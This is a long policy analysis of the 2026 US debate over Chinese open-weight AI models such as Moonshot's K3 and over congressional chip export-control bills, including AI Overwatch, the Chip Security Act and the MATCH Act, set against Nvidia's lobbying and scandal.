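Three senior officials spent weeks debating how far to intervene: the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the secretaries of the treasury and commerce, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick. The New York Times reported their discussions, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises. Five people from government and industry told the newspaper that the options included:

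- sanctions;
- a trade blacklist of Chinese companies that make open models;
- a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those companies.

Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. None of these measures could have recalled K3 once people had downloaded it. They would mainly have affected the company that made it, partly through its supply of compute.

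Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to a blacklisted company. Moonshot's suppliers already needed one for the best AI chips, so blacklisting it would mainly have cut off weaker chips and other equipment. A blacklist evidently does not stop a developer from finding enough compute to build a leading model. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, was already on the Commerce Department's blacklist when it published what a federal standards agency called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

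The cloud ban could have done more, since ChinaTalk had estimated that rented chips were China's largest source of compute. It might also have affected American users of K3. If each of the model's weights takes up one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so merely holding the model would take

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips.

Storing the weights at half the precision would halve the number of H200s needed, but few start-ups own even ten. Most would rent access to K3 from a cloud company. If the licence is permissive, that company can download the weights without dealing with Moonshot. But the House committee found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A cloud company that had to sign one would be doing business with Moonshot, so the ban would have kept K3 from the company's American customers as well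 as keeping American chips from Moonshot.

Start-ups were the first to object to restrictions on Chinese models. "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die," one founder said in Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Nearly 200 start-ups opposed broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta made the same case in private messages and calls. The administration set the measures aside for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

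Diplomacy may also have played a part. President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the administration had accepted the argument for openness.

### The industry letter of July 24

The public part of the campaign was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Nvidia published on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers that signed, such as Meta and Mistral, all published weights already. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

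The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying the highest prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but replied that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can also be breached or misused.

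Accounts of the letter's size differ because Nvidia launched a separate group three days later, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build shared security tools. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories of the letter on August 2, and the copy on Microsoft's website had more than 270 by August 3. The Decoder gives a similar figure, more than 230, for the alliance's membership. Nvidia's announcement of the alliance, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, names only about 120 partners, though the alliance may have grown later.

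The signatories took no position on selling chips abroad. They did not mention export controls or China, although the threat of restrictions on Chinese models had prompted the letter. The word "chips" appears once, in a list of markets where open weights increase competition. They asked policymakers to expand "access to compute for startups and researchers", which means access at home.

This silence probably made the letter easier to sign. Nvidia wants wider sales to China, and AMD, which signed later, had prepared alongside Nvidia to resume sales there in 2025. Microsoft had asked the government to drop the Diffusion Rule's country limits but keep its security standards for data centres, a position compatible with a strict ban on sales to China. Albergotti's (2026) Semafor column, *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, contrasted Nvidia with the leading American laboratories,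 which he thought might want even tighter controls. Google and OpenAI, both leading laboratories, signed the letter, but the column does not name them or quote anyone from either company, so it is weak evidence of what they want.

Even the request for more compute can support opposite policies. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2025 that selling chips to China would raise their price for American companies. On that view, the start-ups' need for compute can be a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia can answer that revenue from foreign sales pays for developing better chips.

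The signatories came closest to the chip dispute when they discussed distillation. They called it a widely used technique and asked the government to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". If distillation saves Chinese developers as much compute as their critics believe, rules on it could affect the value of chip controls as much as further hardware limits would.

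### Anthropic, OpenAI and the charge of self-interest

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied to the letter on July 27. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the model or an American company uses it. The most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army. Amodei therefore wants to stop China from training such a model. He argues that China cannot surpass American models without American chips, based on scaling laws, the observed pattern by which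 models improve as developers use more compute.

He also worries about people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Chip controls would help indirectly by slowing the training of models beyond the reach of American law.

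Amodei treats distillation as a partial way round the chip controls. He says it cannot give China better models than America's, but it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American ones. K3's success on the coding leaderboard is some evidence against this view, but a win at one kind of programming does not refute a claim about which country has the more powerful models overall. A lead of a few months may be enough time to patch software, but Amodei himself thinks that preparing for a new biological weapon would take years.

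Amodei's third proposal, which openness supporters don't share, is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. If the government can stop a developer from publishing a model that fails, the test is a legal limit on publishing weights. Amodei thinks testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he doubts the assumption in the letter that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

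OpenAI's position is less clear. One of its executives had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor, but the company signed the letter within days of its publication. It told the New York Times that both open and closed models had a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. In the reply as The Decoder reports it, OpenAI does not mention chips.

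The newspaper reported that both companies had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and executives at other technology companies feared that the two would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

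Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, but Amodei had already addressed the charge in his post. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also argued against a ban, which makes this more believable. The charge is harder to dismiss for the policies he does support, because a Chinese rival with fewer chips can also serve fewer customers. He had called for chip controls in January 2025, well before the dispute over K3, but DeepSeek was already undercutting American prices by then. On the other side, Nvidia gains from both free models and wider chip sales. The companies' interests are therefore little help in choosing between their chip policies.

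### Two chip policies in place of a ban

On July 15, the day before Moonshot released K3, Albergotti said the government could either tighten export controls to limit the compute available in China or loosen them, as Nvidia wanted, to keep China dependent on American infrastructure. He thought the controls had so far kept Chinese developers from building models fully equal to the best American ones, but had not stopped them from making efficient models by distillation.

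Amodei was the most prominent advocate of tighter limits in July. FDD had also proposed them, and wanted the United States to work with Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. It thought Beijing's discussions about regulating China's most advanced models strengthened the case for controls. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work, American officials would find that work harder to inspect, and limiting hardware would be one of the few ways left to influence it.

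Tighter export controls would not affect K3, whose weights run on chips that Americans already own. They could weaken its successor or leave Moonshot with less compute to serve paying customers. But a chip shortage can also give a developer a reason to publish weights, so controls too loose to stop training might lead to more Chinese open models.

Nvidia's policy would not reduce the number of Chinese open models either, and extra chips would probably make them better. That is a drawback only for people who object to Americans using those models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, did not object, and said that American companies should not be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models. A start-up that rents 20 H200s to run K3 is a customer for American hardware, whoever trained the model. His position on K3 was therefore consistent, but it would do little to reassure an official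 who fears hidden flaws or Chinese influence in the models. It also depended on Beijing letting the chips in, and Beijing was then keeping out nearly all of Nvidia's H200s.

Because neither chip policy covers models that have already been released, both camps had reason to want better American open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter open model from June, scored 47.7 on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3, scored 53.9, Tom's Hardware reported. By early September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

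In November the administration took a large step towards tighter limits with the BIS rule on remote access. On December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as at a crossroads between deals with China and robust enforcement, and called a middle path more likely than either.

### The White House strategy of August 2026

In August the White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which avoided both halves of the dispute. The strategy does not mention open weights, although its list of critical technologies includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models at the centre of the July dispute. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had made open models a strategic goal. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* pointed out the omission but added that the White House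 had yet to publish a more detailed plan for AI. The strategy also concentrates on military and security uses and describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission does not show that the administration had turned against open models.

The White House included semiconductors and specialised AI hardware among the critical technologies but announced no new measure on AI chips. It promised to "strengthen and streamline" export controls by updating them as risks change and removing old ones that get in the way of American companies, a promise that supporters of either chip policy could endorse. Its example of a rule that BIS had already changed concerned drones, which American companies can now export more easily to trusted allies.

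### The House inquiry and its November report

The House had begun its own inquiry before K3. In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb, two American companies that used Chinese models. Anysphere had reportedly built a model for its coding tool, Cursor, from a Moonshot model. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and had called it "fast and cheap". According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen cited a reported estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

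In late July the chairmen wrote to DoorDash, the food-delivery company, which also signed the industry letter. They accepted that businesses had practical reasons to choose Chinese open models, including lower costs and less reliance on a few closed providers. They wanted safeguards for sensitive uses and stronger American open-weight alternatives.

The two committees published their report on November 20. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they recommended building up American open models and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A supporter of openness could accept a rule on federal contracts, since it limits what the government buys and leaves everyone free to publish models. A rule for privately owned infrastructure would go further by limiting what some companies may run, though not what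 developers may release.

The House Homeland Security Committee grouped the recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. None of the headings is about chips, but the chairmen listed subsidised compute among the forms of state support that let Chinese developers sell at a loss. They also noted that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, which is far too little for chip controls to matter.

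The November report covered the part of Moolenaar's programme that dealt with models, and he pursued chip controls separately. Four days before the report appeared, he called the rule on remote access "an important step" in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands. In April his committee had published an investigation into both chip smuggling and distillation (House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Members of Congress were also putting limits on chips into their own bills.

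The committees wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind American ones in critical areas such as cybersecurity. In September, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation. If they are right, chip controls can limit how widely China runs its models without doing much to keep them behind American ones. That strengthens Amodei's argument for acting against distillation in addition to controlling chips, but it weakens the claim that limiting hardware is enough.

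The committees warned mainly that American companies could become dependent on Chinese models. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick had used the same word in 2025 to explain why the United States should sell chips to China. Beijing responded to his policy by restricting imports and promoting domestic chips, and the committees proposed a similar response to Chinese models.

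But open weights create less dependence than chips do. A company that has downloaded K3 can keep running it even if Moonshot withdraws the next version or changes the licence, whereas a developer that needs more chips has to find a supplier willing and allowed to sell them. The committees replied that replacing one of these models can take months, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

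## Autumn 2025 to December 2026: Congress and the chip bills

The Trump administration changed the rules on chip sales several times in 2025 without asking Congress, and members of both parties tried to put firmer limits into law. They usually tried to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The Senate added a fairly mild limit on sales to China in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it two months later. By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add much stricter limits.

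### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia and AMD offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under an American arms embargo. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), a seller would also have had to fill all its outstanding American orders, and could not have offered foreign buyers a better price. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and a lead sponsor of the bill, described it as a simple rule against exporting chips to China while Americans were still waiting for the same chips.

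In late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. ARI, an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI, had lobbied for the bill with American Compass, a conservative think tank. With a backlog that long, the bill would have worked much like a ban on sales to China, because some American order would always have been waiting. If demand had fallen, Nvidia could have sold China whatever BIS was willing to license. The limit therefore depended on demand for the chips rather than on what China could do with them.

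Supporters of open models had a reason to like this approach, because a start-up that downloads a free model still needs chips to run it. Technology companies and their trade groups objected that the bill would restrict competition and weaken innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025).

The GAIN AI Act entered the NDAA in a manager's package, a bundle of amendments that a bill's leaders consider uncontroversial and offer together. The Senate passed the NDAA on October 9, 2025, but House and Senate negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out when they reconciled their versions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision on December 3, five days before President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam,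 2026) attributes the removal to lobbying by both Nvidia and the White House.

Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him. If he is right, the $5 million was about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia would make from selling less advanced chips in China in one quarter of 2026. Part of his idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which required exporters to certify that they were not delaying American orders. But BIS can drop that condition at any time.

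### AI Overwatch

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after the H200 announcement. His first draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, backed the effort in the Senate.

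The bill covers chips exported to China with the government's permission. According to Khawam, the January version treats chips differently depending on how powerful they are and when they first went on sale.

| Chip | BIS rule of January 2026 | AI Overwatch Act, January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | Case-by-case review | Congress has 30 days to block the licence |
| New chip as powerful as the H200, first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Case-by-case review | Ban |
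| B200 (Blackwell) | Presumption of denial | Ban |

The H20 is probably too slow at arithmetic to count, but its fast memory might still bring it under the bill.

The bill's procedure for the H200 comes from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Commerce Department would have to tell two committees about a licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to stop the sale. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

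Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has ultimately stopped one. The procedure has more influence before the formal notice, when the State Department usually tells the committees about a planned sale informally and 20 to 40 days of briefings and bargaining follow. If a committee's chairman or its senior opposition member objects, the department generally holds the sale back. The Commerce Department might or might not do the same with chips, but it would at least have to defend a licence to people outside the administration. It had approved H200 sales to Tencent, for example, although the Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company.

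There would be no review or waiver for Blackwell chips. The ban on new H200-class chips targets Nvidia's habit of designing products that fall just within each limit. It is stricter than the "freeze-in-place" approach that Rhodium Group had attributed to the Biden administration. Because no new chip that powerful could be added to the list, fewer powerful chips would be available to China as Nvidia and AMD retired their old ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had defended the H200 rule on the opposite principle, that limits should change with technology.

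The January version would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It would have loosened the rules for friendly countries, letting American cloud companies that met security standards send chips to their own data centres in most of the world without some of the licences they now need. So the bill's backers accepted part of the case for chip trade, at least where the chips stay under American ownership.

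Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) put the Blackwell ban at two years or more. By July senators had cut the minimum to 18 months. A two-year ban starting in January 2027 would last until about the end of President Trump's term, while an 18-month ban would expire in July 2028, leaving him half a year to decide whether to allow sales.

### The campaign against AI Overwatch

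A few days before the committee vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill over a two-day period. Their posts used very similar phrases, and two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several called it a Democratic bill, although a Republican chairman had written it and most of its cosponsors were Republicans.

The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm with a history of undisclosed paid campaigns. It did not establish who had organised this campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Mast still blamed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and accused him of using "paid minions". Huang had a motive, since he had publicly opposed the bill and Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars from it, but that does not prove he was involved.

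David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, publicly opposed the bill. When a social media post called it an assault on the president's authority, he replied, "Correct." Its supporters included the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, American Compass and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared selling the chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam notes that commercial interests also divided the industry, because chipmakers profit from Chinese customers while AI developers have to compete with them.

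### Smuggled chips, chipmaking machines and rented chips

A law on licences does not address chips that reach China without a licence. In June 2026 Feith urged senators to pass a package of bills that he called interlocking because each closed a gap the others left open.

The Chip Security Act, whose main Senate sponsor is Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, addresses chip smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation had asked for location checks in 2025.

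Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, just across the water in Malaysia, and it cannot tell one company's building from the next. The checks would reveal a chip that had moved to mainland China, which is their main purpose, but not one that a broker had passed to a Chinese subsidiary nearby.

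The MATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, covers the machines that make chips. American companies may not sell some of this equipment to Chinese factories, but the factories buy huge amounts of it from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and some American companies get round the rules by exporting from offshore. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions. If they refused, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines that rely on American technology.

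The bill would also restrict servicing, which may matter as much as sales because China already owns many of these complex machines and they need regular maintenance. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that an earlier version would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to let companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML do the work with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has far more at stake than Nvidia does in its direct Chinese sales.

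Chip-trade supporters should find this bill the easiest to accept, because it would hold Huawei back without stopping Nvidia from selling finished chips to China. ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron would bear the cost, and their governments might well resent it.

The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Export law mainly covers goods that cross borders, so the November 2026 BIS rule had to work through sellers and data centres. The act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over the renting, which would make the policy harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to abandon quietly. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, backed the remote-access language that negotiators later added to AI Overwatch.

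Feith's package also includes two smaller bills. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify foreign companies that copy closed American models through distillation and warn the models' owners. The Chip EQUIP Act would keep Chinese machines out of American chip factories that receive public money.

As Feith and others describe them, none of these bills would stop anyone from publishing a model's weights. The model theft bill protects only closed models, because the weights of open models are already public.

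### Lost sales and tracked hardware

Industry first objects that the bills would lose American companies business. Khawam thinks the ban on new chips would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as each new generation appears. The immediate loss would be much smaller, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China and Beijing was already turning away most H200s. Nvidia would lose the chance to sell if Beijing changed its mind.

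Feith also questions how chip sellers measure success. They count the share of Chinese AI that runs on American chips, but he counts cloud services, models and applications as well. In his view, a Chinese cloud company using Nvidia chips could win customers in Brazil or Indonesia from Amazon and Microsoft, and America would then have sold the chips but lost the rest of the market. This is a fair reply to arguments about market share, but it has less force for a libertarian who does not mind which country's cloud company wins, or for a buyer in Brazil who would like a choice.

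Tracking raises a different worry. People who run open models on their own hardware often do so to keep outsiders from watching them, and a chip that reports its position to an American company conflicts with that aim. Foreign buyers may also fear that Washington could one day control a chip that can report to it. China's internet regulator had cited a similar suspicion against the H20 in 2025. The Chip Security Act is said to require only knowing where a chip is or whether it is still in stock. Neither requires a switch that turns the chip off or access to what it is calculating, and inventory could be monitored through audits with no change to the hardware. But Congress would leave the details to the Commerce Department, so buyers would be relying on future officials to keep the demands modest.

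Compliance also burdens honest buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, says that customers who have already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the BIS rules. He would still accept tracking if it helped get his sales approved. IFP made a similar proposal in 2025, when it suggested exempting chips with anti-smuggling features from some controls.

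### Who should decide what China may buy

Sacks's complaint about the president's power is legally weak, because the Constitution gives Congress authority to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only under laws Congress has passed. In the defence act for fiscal year 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defence goods and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Khawam cites this to show that a statutory limit on chips would have a precedent.

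The same history also shows that a limit set in law is hard to correct when it turns out to be wrong. American satellite makers blamed the change for lost foreign sales, and Congress did not let the president relax it until the defence act for fiscal year 2013. The risk is greater with chips, which change much faster than satellites. A ban that expires after 18 months carries less of this risk than a permanent one.

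Chip-control supporters value that same rigidity because an administration can give up its own rule in a negotiation, but not a statute. The Trump administration had planned to extend export restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Feith told the Senate that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

Libertarians could reasonably take either side. They had attacked BIS for the kind of planning in which officials judge each licence privately, and a fixed limit that Congress debates in public is closer to the rule of law. But a 30-day review gives companies another set of politicians to lobby, and a sale could fail for reasons unrelated to security.

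### Feith's reply on light regulation

The Trump administration has mostly promised AI companies light regulation at home. Critics of the bills say strict chip controls contradict that promise. Feith answers that free enterprise has never required Americans to sell their most sensitive technology to hostile powers, and that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. He says controls let American companies thrive at home and with trusted partners without arming a rival.

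Feith is right on the principle, since American courts cannot punish misuse by the Chinese military. His comparison of AI chips to large rockets is less convincing, because rockets have few civilian uses and chips have many, so a ban on chips interferes with far more ordinary business. The bills also regulate companies outside China. To keep chips out of China, Nvidia would have to monitor products it had sold to companies in friendly countries, and cloud companies would have to investigate who was renting from them. A free-market critic can agree with Feith about hostile powers and still object to these restrictions on business.

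Feith's argument is a problem for people who also support open weights, because it applies to models as well as chips. His example of a technology to keep from China is Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with powerful cyberattack abilities. If the United States may refuse to sell China the chips for building such a model, it is hard to see why, on the same principle, an American company should be free to publish the finished model for China to download. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that the government can count chips but cannot keep weights from spreading. That may well be right, but it concerns what a government can enforce, while Feith's argument concerns what an adversary should have, so a supporter of chip controls who wants open weights needs both arguments.

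The bills' allies in Congress do not all share that combination, so a coalition for chip controls can evidently form without agreement on open weights. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, has called for both tight chip controls and stronger American open-weight models. Warren told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that she wanted to rein in "unlimited development" of AI at home, and that people of every view on regulation could agree to keep American AI from the Chinese military. At the same hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, dismissed the issue of openness, saying that the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

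### Into the defence bill

By mid-July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security. On July 15 all three were in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks's website. The article describes significant opposition to all three in the technology industry, with different companies lobbying on different bills. The administration had not yet taken a public position.

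The measures were some way from becoming law. Democrats had blocked debate on the whole defence bill the day before because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but the full Senate had not. When Huang resigned on November 12, the chip measures were still only part of a proposed amendment (Mollenkamp 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

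### The Nvidia affair

Huang had admitted to an affair a few days earlier. Press reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of spying for the Chinese government, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned.

The scandal gave the bills new momentum in Congress. On the day of the resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Chinese AI companies hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rules tightened. Moolenaar said that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light" on that debate.

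The affair is a good reason to investigate Megaspeed and to ask what Huang told the government, but it offers little evidence about whether chip sales are wise. Nvidia had clear commercial reasons for wanting the sales, and it had been designing chips for the Chinese market since the first controls, before the affair began (in late 2024, by Huang's account). Sacks made the same case for selling as Huang did, and whether that case is right depends on facts such as how many chips Huawei can make.

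House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1 and had asked to interview Nvidia's general counsel the next day. On December 3, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee for nearly four hours. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he expressed "great confidence" in Nvidia's own customers and said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He also said he had never had any sign that Alice Huang was linked to Chinese intelligence.

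His account of the smuggling actually supports the Chip Security Act. If the direct customers are honest, the chips must be diverted later, after they pass to brokers and resellers, when a seller's checks on its own customers can't catch the diversion. His confidence in those customers is also hard to reconcile with the smuggling charges against a co-founder of Super Micro, which remain unproven.

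The committee also wants to question the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences. The committee authorised a subpoena in case he fails to appear on December 17. Lutnick says he will attend.

### What Nvidia now supports

Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it had "confidence in Congress" to work with the administration in deciding which chips may go to countries of concern and how many. It also asked Congress to give the new BIS rules on remote access a basis in law. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

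Nvidia has therefore endorsed the purpose of the Remote Access Security Act, but it has not clearly endorsed the other bills. In its statement, it asked for limits that "adapt" as technology advances, whereas the January version of AI Overwatch fixed its thresholds for at least two years and banned new chips above them. Nvidia also said it favoured "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, which sounds much like the GAIN AI Act. At the hearing, Banks asked Huang how Nvidia could have paid lobbyists to defeat his bill when now "you're saying you're for it". Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

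A company under investigation has good reason to sound cooperative, so Nvidia's lobbying record will be better evidence of what it wants. But the change also makes business sense, because Nvidia gains little from fighting for direct sales to China that Beijing won't allow. It may also hope that clear limits will protect its much larger sales in the rest of Asia.

Nvidia's one concrete step was to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool it introduced in 2025 that verifies the identity and location of its chips. BIS can use the records in its audits. The requirement covers only neoclouds, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, that are based outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date. As announced, the requirement does not cover American cloud companies' foreign data centres, or companies and universities abroad that buy servers for their own use.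 A buyer like the front company in the Super Micro indictment, which allegedly bought servers and passed them to brokers, could also fall outside the requirement unless it rented out chips.

The tool now monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if 100,000 of them were B300s, each worth about 3.8 H100s, they would amount to

100,000 × 3.8 = 380,000 H100-equivalents,

or less than 2% of the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but a law would reach every large chipmaker and would not depend on Nvidia's goodwill. And like any location check, the tool does not show who is renting a chip.

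### The position in early December 2026

On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott approved adding the chip measures to the defence bill. He had not backed them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The package contained Chip Security, MATCH and AI Overwatch. AI Overwatch would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, require a 30-day review of other advanced chips and limit remote access. Leaders expected to release the full text within days.

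The GAIN AI Act failed at the same stage a year earlier, after the Senate passed it but before the final text appeared. This time the leaders who negotiate that text have agreed to the measures, and Nvidia is not publicly fighting them. On the morning of the hearing, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026). That estimate is probably too low given Scott's approval, though negotiators could still weaken the terms.

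President Trump supports Huang and telephoned him twice while Huang was out of his job. But Trump has repeatedly said that Chinese buyers should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would largely write his own policy into law. He has more to lose from the 30-day review, which would let Congress examine the H200 sales he has approved. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending and money for the Iran war. But Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

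Neither chamber had voted on the package by the weekend of December 5 and 6, when Banks urged the Senate to pass it without delay. He said that more than 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. The survey he cited found somewhat less support for strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips, with 57% in favour and 36% against, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A larger share, 64%, wanted chip trade policy to prioritise stopping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad.
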